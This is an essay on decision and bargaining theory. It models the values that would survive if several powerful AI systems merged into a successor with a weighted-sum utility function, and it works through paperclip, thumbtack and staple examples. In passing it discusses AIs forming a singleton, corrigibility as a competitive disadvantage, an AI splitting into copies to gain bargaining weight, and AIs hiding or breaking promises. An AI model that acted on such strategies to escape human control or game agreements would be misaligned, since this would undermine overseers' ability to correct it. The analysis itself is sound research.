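# Merged utility functions as a model of what values remain when several AI systems bargain over the future

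## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

A multipolar transition is a passage to very advanced AI in which several AI systems or human factions hold real power and no single one controls the outcome. In the more familiar scenario, one system improves itself until it has no rivals. Millidge (2025), in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, calls these scenarios AI polytheism and AI monotheism, respectively. Under monotheism, the future heads toward whatever the one system values. Its direction is harder to predict under polytheism, because the parties might fight until one remains. They might also compete indefinitely, in which case the values that survive are those of whoever is best at acquiring resources and making copies. Or they might strike a deal, whose terms would then determine what the future looks like.

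One proposal is that the parties can avoid the losses of both war and trade by building a merged successor, a new agent that takes over their resources and pursues a combination of their goals. War wastes resources that every party could have used. Peaceful trade avoids that waste, but the parties must keep spending resources on haggling, policing contracts and guarding what they own. If the successor is rational in the standard sense, and never passes up a gain for one party that would leave the others no worse off, it will maximize a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions, in which each party's utility is multiplied by a number, its weight, and the results are added. The values that remain after the transition are then the values in that sum.

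### Utility functions and their missing units

A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is for an agent, such that the agent prefers the option with the higher expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) builds one for a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. That ranking doesn't show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. To find out, we can offer the traveller a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjust the odds until the gamble is exactly as attractive as a sure trip to Bangkok. If this happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, and we set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, then Bangkok's utility is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. This sum of each prize's utility times its probability is the gamble's expected utility.

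John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences meet a few conditions will always act as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. One condition is that its preferences are not circular. An agent that would swap A for B, B for C, and then pay a dollar to swap C for A ends up where it started, a dollar poorer, and a trading partner can repeat the trick. This is much of the reason for expecting very capable AIs to have utility functions, or at least to behave as if they did. The argument concerns what such agents would gain from coherent preferences, and it does not establish that any AI built from a neural network has a goal that someone could extract and write down.

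The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If Amsterdam is assigned 1 and Cardiff 5 instead, Bangkok gets 4, and the new scale describes the same preferences. In general, multiplying a utility function by any positive number and adding any constant doesn't change the preferences it represents. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook, compares utility in this respect to everyday temperature rather than length. An arm that is four times as long as a pencil in centimetres is also four times as long in inches, but 20 degrees Celsius is not "twice as warm" as 10, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

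The choice of scale hardly matters for one agent, but it matters a great deal for two. Suppose two travellers have exactly the preferences above, and a planner with one ticket to Cardiff and one to Bangkok wants to maximize the sum of their utilities. On the 0-to-1 scale, both ways of handing out the tickets tie at 1.75. If the first traveller's utilities are written on the 1-to-5 scale instead, sending the first traveller to Cardiff gives 5 + 0.75 = 5.75, and sending the second gives 4 + 1 = 5. The first traveller now gets Cardiff, although nobody's preferences have changed. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, one traveller's three options might range from living hell to a dream come true and the other's from bad to quite bad, and the two scales could still look identical.

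A weight in a merged utility function both converts between the parties' units of utility, which have no common measure, and expresses how much each party counts. "Equal weights" or "60-40" therefore means nothing until someone has fixed the scale of each party's utility function.

### What a deal has to beat

The best-known pair of bargaining AIs in this literature comes from the blogger Scott Alexander. In *The Hour I First Believed*, Alexander (2018) imagines that humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, aliens in the Andromeda Galaxy build one that wants thumbtacks, and the AIs meet somewhere between the two galaxies.

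Suppose the two AIs have 100 star systems to divide (all numbers here are invented). Half are rich in paperclip material, and each of these can yield 3 units of paperclips or 1 unit of thumbtacks. Each of the others can yield 1 unit of paperclips or 3 of thumbtacks. Each AI's utility is the amount of its own product, so its values are linear, meaning that each further unit is worth as much as the last. Suppose also that a war would wreck a fifth of the systems of each kind, and that the paperclip maker would have a 60 percent chance of winning. The winner would take all the remaining systems, which are enough to make 160 units of its product.

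| Outcome | Paperclips | Thumbtacks |
|---|---|---|
| War (expected amounts) | 96 | 64 |
| Each keeps 25 systems of each kind, no trade | 100 | 100 |
| Each kind of system makes what it is best at | 150 | 150 |
| Paperclips everywhere | 200 | 0 |

The first row is the disagreement point, which is what each party expects to get if no deal is made. The disagreement point need not be a war. If the two AIs would instead settle into a cold peace with half the stars each, the second row is the disagreement point, and the thumbtack maker, which would have accepted 65 before, will refuse anything under 100. In the standard formal version, given in Baumann's *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a two-party bargaining problem is a set of feasible outcomes plus a disagreement point, and a solution is a rule for picking one outcome from the set. Theorists usually set the disagreement point to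 zero for both sides, perhaps because utility has no natural zero.

The third and fourth rows lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of feasible outcomes in which no party can gain without another losing. The second row does not, since both AIs can move from 100 to 150. The frontier in this example bulges outward, running from 200 paperclips and no thumbtacks, through 150 of each, to 200 thumbtacks and no paperclips.

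The weighted sum comes from that bulge. One can draw a straight line through any point on such a frontier so that every feasible outcome lies on one side, and the slope of the line corresponds to a pair of weights. Whatever rule the parties use to choose a point on the frontier, maximizing the weighted sum with some pair of weights would therefore select the same point (or, where the frontier is straight, a tie that includes it). The argument works only if the set of feasible outcomes has no dents, which is true if the parties can also randomize between outcomes, and if the parties agree on the probabilities involved.

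A goal's weight is not its share of the output, though. With the units in the table, a successor that gives paperclips a weight of 0.6 and thumbtacks 0.4 makes 150 of each, as it would with equal weights. It makes a different mix only when one weight passes 3/4. Choosing weights that both sides would accept requires a formula that starts from the disagreement point.

### Merger and partition

A partition is a deal that divides resources among the parties and lets each keep its own goals. The obvious partition for the two AIs gives each of them half the universe. For some parties, a partition is nearly perfect. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a society in which most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority are total utilitarians, who want as much happiness in the universe as possible. The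 majority takes the Milky Way, the minority takes all the other reachable galaxies, and both get a future close to the best they could imagine.

In a merger, by contrast, neither AI keeps a separate stake. Alexander gives two advantages of this arrangement. The successor can put every resource to its best use without trading, and it can present a united front to any third party. A third advantage is enforcement. Suppose the two AIs agree to draw lots for the whole prize instead of fighting, and the paperclip maker gets the same 60 percent chance it would have in a war. If it loses the draw, it still has its fleet and can attack anyway, again with a 60 percent chance of winning. Its overall chance becomes 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 84 percent (ignoring the damage from the war), so the thumbtack maker has no reason to sign. Any treaty that leaves the fleets in place has this problem. A merger avoids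 it because once both sides have handed everything to a successor, no one is left who could break the deal.

A successor would also look for what Forethought calls hybrid goods, which satisfy both parties' values at once. If one party cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, a single population of blissful and wise beings serves both with the same resources. Dividing the resources would instead produce two populations, each half the size. Forethought considers hybrid goods unlikely when both parties have linear values and each has a very specific idea of the best use of matter; an object can't be both an ideal paperclip and an ideal thumbtack, for example.

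The same essay also gives a reason that weakens the case for merging over trading. Forethought expects superintelligence to make iron-clad contracts possible and transaction costs tiny relative to the gains. In the example above, swapping 25 systems for 25 others takes the two AIs from 100 each to 150 each without a merger. If contracts become that good, partition plus trade leads to nearly the same outcome as merging, and the weighted sum describes that outcome even though no merged agent exists. Otherwise, the choice between merger and partition makes a real difference to what gets built.

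### From a mailing list to a strategic worry

The idea predates the example of paperclips and thumbtacks. The computer engineer Wei Dai raised it in *trade or merge?* (16 July 2008), a post to SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence and the far future. Dai started with two corporations that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to cover the costs of bargaining and enforcement, and they miss some deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they face agency costs instead, the expense of getting managers and staff to work for the owners' interests. Dai argued that agency costs mostly disappear for AIs, because the parties can check once, while they are building the new AI, that it will pursue the agreed utility function. Dai thought this much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running, but gave no argument for that beyond its plausibility.

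Dai concluded from this that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton, one agent in charge of everything. AIs that cannot merge could rewrite themselves to share one combined utility function, with a trusted third party to check the rewriting. That process might stop once only two blocs remain, because there would be no third party left. Less than two months later, *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) raised the first serious objection to Dai's own proposal by describing cases in which two rational AIs would turn down a weighted-sum merger.

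Alexander gave the idea its popular name, the "values handshake", in a half-joking post about theology dated 1 April 2018. The post contains the fullest list of reasons not to fight. Either side might lose and vanish. Both would use resources for weapons that they could have used to make paperclips or thumbtacks. The winner might end up weak enough for a third party to destroy, and the loser might do something desperate, such as destroying the universe. Two superintelligences might also both foresee the result. Alexander has them merge in proportion to their strength, so that a 60 percent chance of victory becomes a "60-40 mix", but doesn't define exactly what that mix is.

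Dai (2019), in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, drew two practical worries from the proposal. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that humans could live safely among far more capable machines, as retirees live in a foreign country, provided the machines kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property. Dai answered that AIs able to merge their utility functions would not need such laws. Dai also pointed out that a corrigible AI, meaning one that lets humans shut it down or change how it works, seemingly could not merge with an AI that is not corrigible. If merging is a competitive advantage, corrigibility puts an AI at a disadvantage that its designers may not have considered.

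Both points assume that merging is easy for AIs, which is still an open question. An AI that can copy itself anywhere may be able to break a promise and hide more easily than a human can. An AI that shows its source code to a rival has to convince the rival that this is the code it runs. The parties also have to agree on how much weight each one's utility function gets in the merged one.

### Why anyone wants the answer

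The first reason is to judge what values would remain after a multipolar transition. How good a world with many powerful parties would be, by anyone's standards, depends on the bargain they reach, even though people sometimes describe such a world as safer than one with a single powerful party. Forethought notes that the result of any bargaining depends on how power is distributed and what happens if talks fail. The stakes in its essay are large. William MacAskill, who co-wrote it, had earlier put the expected value of the future, given survival, at under 1 percent of what it might be. He raised that estimate to between 5 and 10 percent because of arguments about moral convergence and trade between different values.

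The second reason is that Earth may not be the only place where this happens. Bostrom, in *AI creation and the cosmic host*, gives several reasons to think that other advanced civilizations exist. One is that a universe with the right geometry is infinite and so contains infinitely many of them. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argues that people who care what happens in such places have a reason to take their inhabitants' values into account, because doing so makes it more likely that agents there who reason similarly do the same. Anyone who accepts this argument needs some estimate of what those values are.

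It is hard to estimate how far one's own values overlap with those of a civilization that has passed through a multipolar transition. Finnveden, in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, scores this overlap for each distant civilization, where 1 means caring equally about benefits to either set of values, and assumes for simplicity that everyone in a civilization shares the same values. That assumption is false if the civilization's factions partitioned, and roughly true if they merged, although the shared values are then a compromise that none of the original factions held. Alexander's post avoids the difficulty by assuming that each universe produces a single superintelligence in full control. The commentary in Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed* objects that some universes may hold several competing AIs. It also raises the possibility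 that, if most civilizations fail to give their AIs the values they intended, much of any cosmic compromise will consist of values that nobody meant to create.

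## Paperclips and thumbtacks: how the weights are set

In *The Hour I First Believed*, a paperclip AI with a 60 percent chance of winning a war gets the larger share of a "60-40 mix" in the merged successor. This could mean that the successor uses 60 percent of all matter for paperclips, that it draws lots once with a 60 percent chance of making only paperclips from then on, or that it maximizes 0.6 × paperclips + 0.4 × thumbtacks. Only the weighted sum is a merged utility function, and a successor that maximizes it can behave very differently from one that splits the matter or draws lots.

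### Why a weighted sum at all

The classic argument comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, asked how the preferences of a group should relate to those of its members. The resulting aggregation theorem needs four assumptions:

- Each member ranks gambles as an expected-utility maximizer would.
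- So does the group, or whoever acts for it.
- Everyone uses the same probabilities.
- If every member finds one gamble at least as good as another, the group does too, and if some member also finds it strictly better, so does the group. This is the Pareto principle.

Given all four, the group's utility function has to be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, give or take a constant.

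Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) prove this in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* with an example about fruit. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and a coconut is the worst thing either can get. They face two gambles on a fair coin. In the "together" gamble, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both a coconut. In the "apart" gamble, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut in both gambles, so she is indifferent between them, and Bob is indifferent for the same reason. By the Pareto principle, the group must be indifferent too.

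Let the group's value for two coconuts be 0. The "together" gamble is then worth half the value of pleasing both. The "apart" gamble is worth half the value of pleasing Ann alone plus half the value of pleasing Bob alone. Since the group values the two gambles equally, pleasing both is worth as much as pleasing Ann plus pleasing Bob. A similar substitution shows that the value of pleasing Ann alone is her utility for the apple times a constant. That constant is her weight, and it measures how much the group values moving her from the bottom of her scale to the top while Bob stays at the bottom of his.

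Someone who cares about equality can resist this. Ann and Bob always end up equally well off in the "together" gamble, while one of them always loses out in the "apart" gamble, so an egalitarian group might prefer "together" even though neither member does. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite several philosophers who, for this sort of reason, accept the Pareto principle when outcomes are certain but reject it when they are uncertain. The objection matters more for a society than for two AIs that have no interest in equality. The weighted-sum conclusion is also fairly robust. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, shows that if a group breaks the Pareto conditions by no more than some small amount, its utility function stays within half that amount of a weighted sum.

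Another way to derive the weighted sum suits bargaining better because it doesn't assume that the group already has a utility function. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two players who build a machine to act for both of them. The machine can start by choosing a policy at random. If one policy gives the players (3, 0) and another gives (0, 3), a fair coin gives them an expected (1.5, 1.5), and other odds give the other points on the line between. Mixing policies this way makes the set of achievable pairs "convex", meaning that it has no dents, so the straight-line argument from the star systems example supplies weights for every point on the frontier. The post *A fungibility theorem* draws the same contrast with Harsanyi's theorem, which starts from a group that already has a utility function, whereas the convexity argument derives one from the requirement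 that nothing go to waste.

Both arguments depend on shared beliefs. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that Harsanyi's result holds for known risks, such as coin tosses, but not when people have to judge the probabilities for themselves. Critch shows that when players have different beliefs, a fixed weighted sum of their utilities generally passes up an option they would all prefer (the example of Alice and Bob's cake, below, shows why). Alexander avoids the problem by stipulating that his AIs agree on the odds.

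The theorem also does not specify the weights. Harsanyi held that whether the weights have an objective basis depends on how much factual information is available about the individuals. If one AI wants paperclips and the other wants thumbtacks, it is hard to see what fact would settle how many thumbtacks are as good as one paperclip.

### A weight is not a share

Suppose the only resource is 100 tonnes of metal, and each tonne makes either one crate of paperclips or one crate of thumbtacks. Both AIs have linear values. They build a successor that maximizes 0.6 × paperclips + 0.4 × thumbtacks, counted in crates.

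Each tonne adds 0.6 to the total if it becomes paperclips and 0.4 if it becomes thumbtacks, so the successor makes 100 crates of paperclips, which scores 60. Dividing the metal 60-40 would score only 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52. The thumbtack AI traded a 40 percent chance of victory for a weight of 0.4 and got no thumbtacks. A weight of 0.49 would also have produced none. At exactly 0.5, every division of the metal scores the same, so the weighted sum doesn't determine which one the successor picks (see the case of paperclips and staples, below).

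If the AIs get diminishing returns from their products, the successor makes a mixture of the two, but each product's share of the output generally doesn't equal its weight. If each AI's utility is the square root of its output, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 lead to about 69 crates of paperclips and 31 of thumbtacks. With logarithmic utility, where every doubling of output is worth the same to the AI, the result is exactly 60 and 40. Alexander's phrase can therefore describe both the weights and the output, but only for AIs with a special kind of utility function, which a paperclip maximizer in the usual sense doesn't have.

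### Nash's solution

If weights don't track shares, two AIs can't sensibly negotiate by haggling over weights directly. They need some other way to pick an outcome, and can work out afterwards which weights would produce it. The standard way comes from the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, idealizes two bargainers who are highly rational, know each other's preferences and have equal bargaining skill. He asks what each should expect to gain and puts four conditions on the answer:

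- The parties never settle for an outcome if another is better for both.
- Changing the units or the zero point of a utility function changes nothing.
- If the set of possible gains looks the same from both sides, the parties gain equally.
- If the parties would choose some outcome from a long menu, they still choose it after other items disappear from the menu.

The last condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Nash defends it by imagining that the two parties have found a fair bargain. They should then be willing to promise not to pursue alternatives they weren't going to choose anyway, and the promise should not change the bargain.

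Only one rule meets all four conditions. Write u for what a party gets and d for what it gets at the disagreement point. The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible outcome that maximizes the product of the gains:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Maximizing a product instead of a sum has the advantage that the choice of outcome does not depend on units. If the paperclip AI counts single paperclips instead of boxes of a hundred, every product becomes a hundred times larger, so the same outcome still has the largest product.

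The proof also yields the weights. If we measure each party's gain in units that make it 1 at the solution, the product of the gains there is also 1, and no feasible outcome has a higher product. No feasible pair of gains can then add up to more than 2. For example, if gains of (2.5, 0) were possible, the parties could agree to a lottery with a 10 percent chance of (2.5, 0) and a 90 percent chance of the solution. Their expected gains would be (1.15, 0.9), whose product is 1.035, contradicting the maximum of 1. Any other pair that adds up to more than 2 produces the same contradiction if its chance in the lottery is small enough.

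In these units, then, the Nash solution maximizes the plain sum of the gains. To get back to the original units, divide each party's utility by what it gains at the solution. The implied weights are therefore

w₁ : w₂ = 1/(u₁ − d₁) : 1/(u₂ − d₂)

In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack have nine objects between them and no money. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, so the formula gives weights of 1/12 for Bill and 1/5 for Jack. A merged successor that owned all nine objects would give each one to whoever has the higher weighted utility for it. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, but 2/12 is less than 1/5, so Jack gets it. The knife is worth 6 to Bill and 2 to Jack, and 6/12 is more than 2/5, so Bill gets it. The other seven objects also go where Nash's bargain puts them.

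Under this formula, the player with the smaller gain gets the larger weight. The weights act as an exchange rate that makes the two gains count equally, and they should not be read as a measure of importance. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) gives an example in which one player has 10 units of a resource and linear values, while the other has 5 units and diminishing returns. In the Nash solution, each player spends about 1.85 units on the second player's goal. The richer player gains roughly 1.3 and the poorer one 0.68, so the player with twice the resources has a weight of about 0.35.

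The outcome is stranger with a single metal. Suppose a war would destroy 20 of the 100 tonnes, so that the paperclip AI can expect 48 crates from fighting and the thumbtack AI 32. Nash shows that when both sides value a common currency linearly, they split the profit equally. Here the profit is the 20 tonnes saved by peace, so each AI gets 10 crates more than it would expect from war, for a total of 58 crates of paperclips and 42 of thumbtacks. Because the gains are equal, the weights are 50-50, even though the odds of winning the war are 60-40.

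### Iron and tin

As with the star systems, the AIs gain more from merging when resources differ. Suppose they have one unit of iron and one unit of tin. The iron can make 2 paperclips or 1 thumbtack, and the tin can make 1 paperclip or 2 thumbtacks (in quadrillions, say). If both metals go to one product, they make 3 of it.

A war destroys 20 percent of each metal, which leaves the winner enough to make 2.4 units of its product. With a 60 percent chance of winning, the paperclip AI expects 0.6 × 2.4 = 1.44 from war, and the thumbtack AI expects 0.4 × 2.4 = 0.96, so the disagreement point is (1.44, 0.96).

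A treaty that divides both metals 60-40 gives the parties (1.8, 1.2). A lottery for everything at the same odds has the same expected result. Each AI does 25 percent better than in a war, but the treaty still wastes a good deal, because some iron becomes thumbtacks and some tin becomes paperclips.

If all the iron goes to paperclips and all the tin to thumbtacks, the outcome is (2, 2), a corner of the Pareto frontier. From there, making another paperclip takes tin that would have made 2 thumbtacks, and making another thumbtack takes iron that would have made 2 paperclips. The gains over war at (2, 2) are 0.56 and 1.04, and their product is 0.582. Moving slightly from the corner in either direction lowers the product, so (2, 2) is the Nash solution.

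The power gap affects the weights but not what the successor makes. The weights are proportional to 1/0.56 and 1/1.04, which gives 0.65 for paperclips and 0.35 for thumbtacks. Any successor whose weight for paperclips is between 1/3 and 2/3 produces (2, 2), because within that range neither product is valuable enough to justify using the wrong metal. Alexander's weights of 0.6 and 0.4 therefore lead to the same sensible outcome here, but to a disastrous one for the thumbtack AI when there is only one metal.

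The stronger AI gains from this bargain, but less than its rival does. It gets 2, compared with 1.44 from a war or 1.8 from the treaty. Its advantage starts to show once it becomes somewhat larger, as the following calculations illustrate with the same metals and the same 20 percent destruction.

| Paperclip AI's chance of winning | Expected from war | Nash solution | Paperclip weight |
|---|---|---|---|
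| 50% | (1.20, 1.20) | (2.00, 2.00) | 0.50 |
| 60% | (1.44, 0.96) | (2.00, 2.00) | 0.65 |
| 70% | (1.68, 0.72) | (2.16, 1.68) | 0.67 |
| 80% | (1.92, 0.48) | (2.34, 1.32) | 0.67 |
| 90% | (2.16, 0.24) | (2.52, 0.96) | 0.67 |

Until the odds reach about 61 percent, the weight rises with them and the output stays the same. Above that, the output changes and the weight stays at 2/3, where the successor is indifferent about what to make from tin. Someone who knew only that the weights were 2/3 and 1/3 therefore couldn't tell whether the successor's parents had been nearly equal or one had been overwhelmingly strong.

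Alexander has both AIs rewrite their own programming. If they did so separately, without pooling their resources, they would also have to adopt the same weights, because Treutlein proves that parties who maximize differently weighted sums generally miss the Pareto frontier. Suppose each AI holds half of each metal and puts a weight of 0.7 on its own product and 0.3 on the other's. Since 0.7 is above 2/3, the paperclip AI uses even its tin for paperclips, and the thumbtack AI uses even its iron for thumbtacks. The total is (1.5, 1.5), the same as if neither had compromised.

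### Other solutions and what they mean by power

In Nash's solution, a party's power comes only from its disagreement utility and the shape of the feasible set. A bigger fleet matters only if it changes what the parties would get without a deal.

Many people find Nash's fourth condition hard to accept. Suppose that in the iron and tin case, tin can no longer be turned into paperclips. The most the paperclip AI can get is now 2 paperclips instead of 3. Nash's solution is still (2, 2), because that was the solution when more outcomes were possible (provided that war still yields the same amounts). But one might think that the paperclip AI could previously demand something in return for not using the tin, and that it no longer can.

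Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replace Nash's independence condition with the requirement that a party never do worse because its own best options have improved. This leads to a different unique solution. Each party's ideal is the most it could get while the other still does as well as it would in a war, and the solution is the point on the frontier where both parties achieve the same fraction of their ideal gain.

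For iron and tin the ideals are 2.52 paperclips and 2.28 thumbtacks, and the solution is about (2.11, 1.78), where each AI achieves 62 percent of the gain it could have hoped for. So the power gap does leave a trace here. The thumbtack AI's poor prospects in a war raise the most that the paperclip AI could hope to extract, and the rule rewards that. If turning tin into paperclips becomes impossible, the paperclip AI's ideal drops to 2, and the solution moves to about (1.90, 2.05), with the stronger party now getting less than the weaker one. (Some versions of the rule define the ideal as the best outcome in the whole feasible set, whether or not the other party would accept it. The numbers change slightly, to about (2.09, 1.81) in the original case.)

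Other rules keep part of Nash's condition. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) derives a family of such rules, in which an arbitrator computes a separate set of weights for every possible outcome. Nash's solution is an extreme case of this family.

Treutlein objects that the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule ignores how many parties share a goal. Suppose three players have a surplus of 1 to divide, and two of them want the same thing. Under this rule, the shared goal gets half the surplus and the third player's goal gets the other half, as if the pair were one player. Under Nash's solution, the shared goal gets two thirds, because its gain appears twice in the product of the players' gains. That may be fairer for human partners, but it seems to give AIs an incentive to cheat. A paperclip AI that expects a Nash bargain could split into two identical AIs before the talks. If the thumbtack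 AI accepted both as parties, paperclips would get two thirds of the surplus instead of half.

The asymmetric Nash solution allows for unequal influence openly. It drops the condition that the parties must gain equally in a symmetric situation and maximizes

(u₁ − d₁)^α₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^α₂

where the exponents are positive and add up to 1. The implied weight of each party is then proportional to its exponent divided by its gain. If the surplus is a single resource that both parties value linearly, exponents of 0.6 and 0.4 divide it exactly 60-40, so these exponents are perhaps the nearest thing in bargaining theory to what Alexander had in mind. With iron and tin they give (2.09, 1.82) if war is the disagreement point. That calculation uses the odds of victory twice, though, once to find what each AI would get from a war and again in the exponents. If the exponents are to stand for something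 other than military strength, the theory doesn't specify what it is.

| Rule, with war at (1.44, 0.96) | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | Source of the stronger AI's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide both metals 60-40 | 1.80 | 1.20 | Odds of victory, applied directly to resources |
| Nash | 2.00 | 2.00 | Disagreement point (too weak to matter here) |
| Asymmetric Nash, exponents 0.6 and 0.4 | 2.09 | 1.82 | Disagreement point and an assumed exponent |
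| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 2.11 | 1.78 | Disagreement point and best attainable outcome |

The economist Ariel Rubinstein supplied one explanation of the exponents in 1982, with a model of how bargaining proceeds. Two parties take turns proposing a division, and the other can accept or make a counter-offer in the next round. Delay is costly to both. Suppose that each round of waiting costs the paperclip AI 1 percent of the value of a deal and the thumbtack AI 2 percent. A party that makes an offer has no reason to concede more than the other could get by refusing and waiting one round. Let x be the paperclip AI's share of the surplus when it makes the offer, and y the thumbtack AI's share when it does. Then

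x = 1 − 0.98y and y = 1 − 0.99x

The solution is x = 0.67 and y = 0.34. The paperclip AI gets about two thirds of the surplus whoever starts, because waiting hurts it half as much as it hurts the thumbtack AI. Neither AI rejects an offer in this equilibrium, since both can foresee where the haggling would lead. As the rounds get shorter, the outcome approaches an asymmetric Nash solution with exponents of 2/3 for the paperclip AI and 1/3 for the thumbtack AI. In the iron and tin case, with war still the disagreement point, those exponents give (2.16, 1.68). The paperclip AI would need a 70 percent chance of victory to get as much from the ordinary Nash solution, so its patience helps it as much as raising its chance of victory by ten percentage points would.

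Parties may also hurry to agree because talks can collapse. In that version of the model, each refusal carries a small risk that bargaining ends for good. Treutlein notes that as this risk shrinks toward zero, the outcome approaches the ordinary Nash solution. This result is a good reason to take Nash's formula seriously for AIs that might go to war if talks fail, since it does not depend on anyone finding the axioms attractive. It does assume that both sides see the same risk and understand each other's preferences.

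The reasons one superintelligence might be less patient than another are mostly guesswork. An AI that only cares about the number of paperclips this century would be in a great hurry. So would one that expects its makers to shut it down, or that is losing ground to a third party. But two AIs that care about the total over all time lose about the same fraction of what they could achieve when distant galaxies become unreachable, so neither has much of an advantage in waiting.

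### Are the odds of winning a war the right measure of power?

Alexander treats the chance of victory as a natural stand-in for strength. In the Nash solution, it is only one of the things that determine what each party would get without a deal, and the amount the war would destroy matters about as much. In the iron and tin case with odds of 60-40, a war that would destroy everything puts the disagreement point at (0, 0) whatever the odds, and the merger gives (2, 2). The merger gives the same result for any war that would destroy more than a sixth of the metal. If the war would destroy nothing, the disagreement point is (1.8, 1.2) and the solution is (2.1, 1.8). An AI with the better army therefore gets a better deal when a war would destroy little, at its weaker rival's expense.

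The odds are also irrelevant if neither party would fight. The opening example of 100 star systems showed how much depends on whether the alternative to a deal is war or a cold peace. Nash excluded war from his first model, in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without its consent. Putting expected war losses into the formula is a reasonable extension, but it assumes the parties know what would happen after a breakdown. If they can commit in advance to doing something more harmful, the disagreement point depends on their strategies, as in the button case below.

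Being needed is another source of bargaining power. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, model a company that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular market. The two bargain over the revenue before either invests. They end up sharing the profits even when one faces much higher costs than the other, because if the specialist walks away, the revenue from its market is lost, and if it is the only specialist, there is no product at all. Similarly, suppose the paperclip AI owns all the tin, the thumbtack AI owns all the iron, and neither can attack. Each makes 1 without a deal and 2 by trading. The paperclip AI's bargaining power comes entirely from its tin, which it has little use for itself.

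Human negotiators don't agree on what size entitles a party to, either. Nalebuff (2019) describes a negotiation with a partner 2,000 times as large as Nalebuff's side. The partner could buy ingredients more cheaply, so working together would save $5 million, and the two sides had to decide how to split the savings. One can judge a split by what each side gains or by how much each gives up relative to its ideal outcome. When the two perspectives conflict, Nalebuff observes, each side picks the one that favours it, and the same goes for the axioms of Nash and of Kalai and Smorodinsky. In the iron and tin case, the paperclip AI would argue for Kalai-Smorodinsky and the thumbtack AI for Nash, and even if both were perfectly rational, they would still have to bargain over which solution to use.

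The costs of force might settle that question. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, studies economies in which agents can depart from the accepted norm and impose an outcome, but only at a cost, and asks which norms are easiest to sustain. The answer depends on the technology available for imposing outcomes, and can be the Nash solution, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, an equal split of the money or something else. If this carries over to AIs, who would win an all-out war would matter less than how much it costs each side to take a little more than the agreement allows. But neither side can take more after a merger, so these costs could influence the terms only while the two parents still exist. The thumbtack AI would have to get its terms written into the successor before handing over its share of the metal.

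## Paperclips and staples: goals that a fixed weighted sum cannot reconcile

Dai's September 2008 case against voluntary mergers involves one AI that wants paperclips and another that wants staples. Each gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60 percent of the accessible universe becomes the item it wants, and 0 otherwise.

Each AI needs 60 percent of the universe, so at most one can succeed. But both can fail, for instance by fighting a war that devastates everything or by converting half the universe each. An equal split is therefore worthless to them, though it would satisfy both completely if the threshold were 50 percent.

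### Why one AI refuses

Suppose the AIs build a successor that adds up their two utility functions with equal weights. It can reach only one of the goals, so it picks the likelier one. If it would have a 95 percent chance of success with paperclips and a 94 percent chance with staples (invented figures), it works only on paperclips, and the staple AI's chance of reaching its goal drops to zero. The staple AI can foresee this, so it refuses to merge.

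Adjusting the weights doesn't help. If the weight on staples goes up from 0.5 to 0.503, the successor works only on staples, and now the paperclip AI refuses. The goals tie at only one pair of weights between these. A successor with those weights has no reason to prefer either goal, and the slightest change in the cost of wire would determine whether it used the universe for paperclips or staples.

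Both AIs would accept a lottery, though. Dai writes that an AI should agree to merge only if merging gives it close to a 50 percent chance of reaching its original goal. That is about right for evenly matched AIs whose war would rarely ruin both. In general, the odds each AI will accept depend on what it expects from fighting. Suppose the paperclip AI would win 60 percent of wars, but one war in five would leave too little for either goal. Without a deal, the paperclip AI then has a 48 percent chance of success and the staple AI has 32 percent. A lottery between two successors, one certain to achieve the paperclip goal and the other the staple goal, adds 20 percentage points to the combined chance of success. The Nash solution splits these points equally, giving the paperclip AI a 58 percent chance and the staple AI 42 percent.

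The amount a war destroys matters differently for these two AIs than for AIs with linear values. A war that destroys a fifth of all matter leaves the winner with 80 percent of the universe, which is more than enough. If every war destroyed exactly a fifth, fighting would be as good as a lottery for them, and they would gain nothing by merging.

### Dai's conclusion

The successor can't share its parents' liking for the lottery. The AIs need a successor that ranks the coin flip above both certain paperclips and certain staples. No expected-utility maximizer does that, because the expected utility of a coin flip between two options is the average of their utilities, which never exceeds the higher one.

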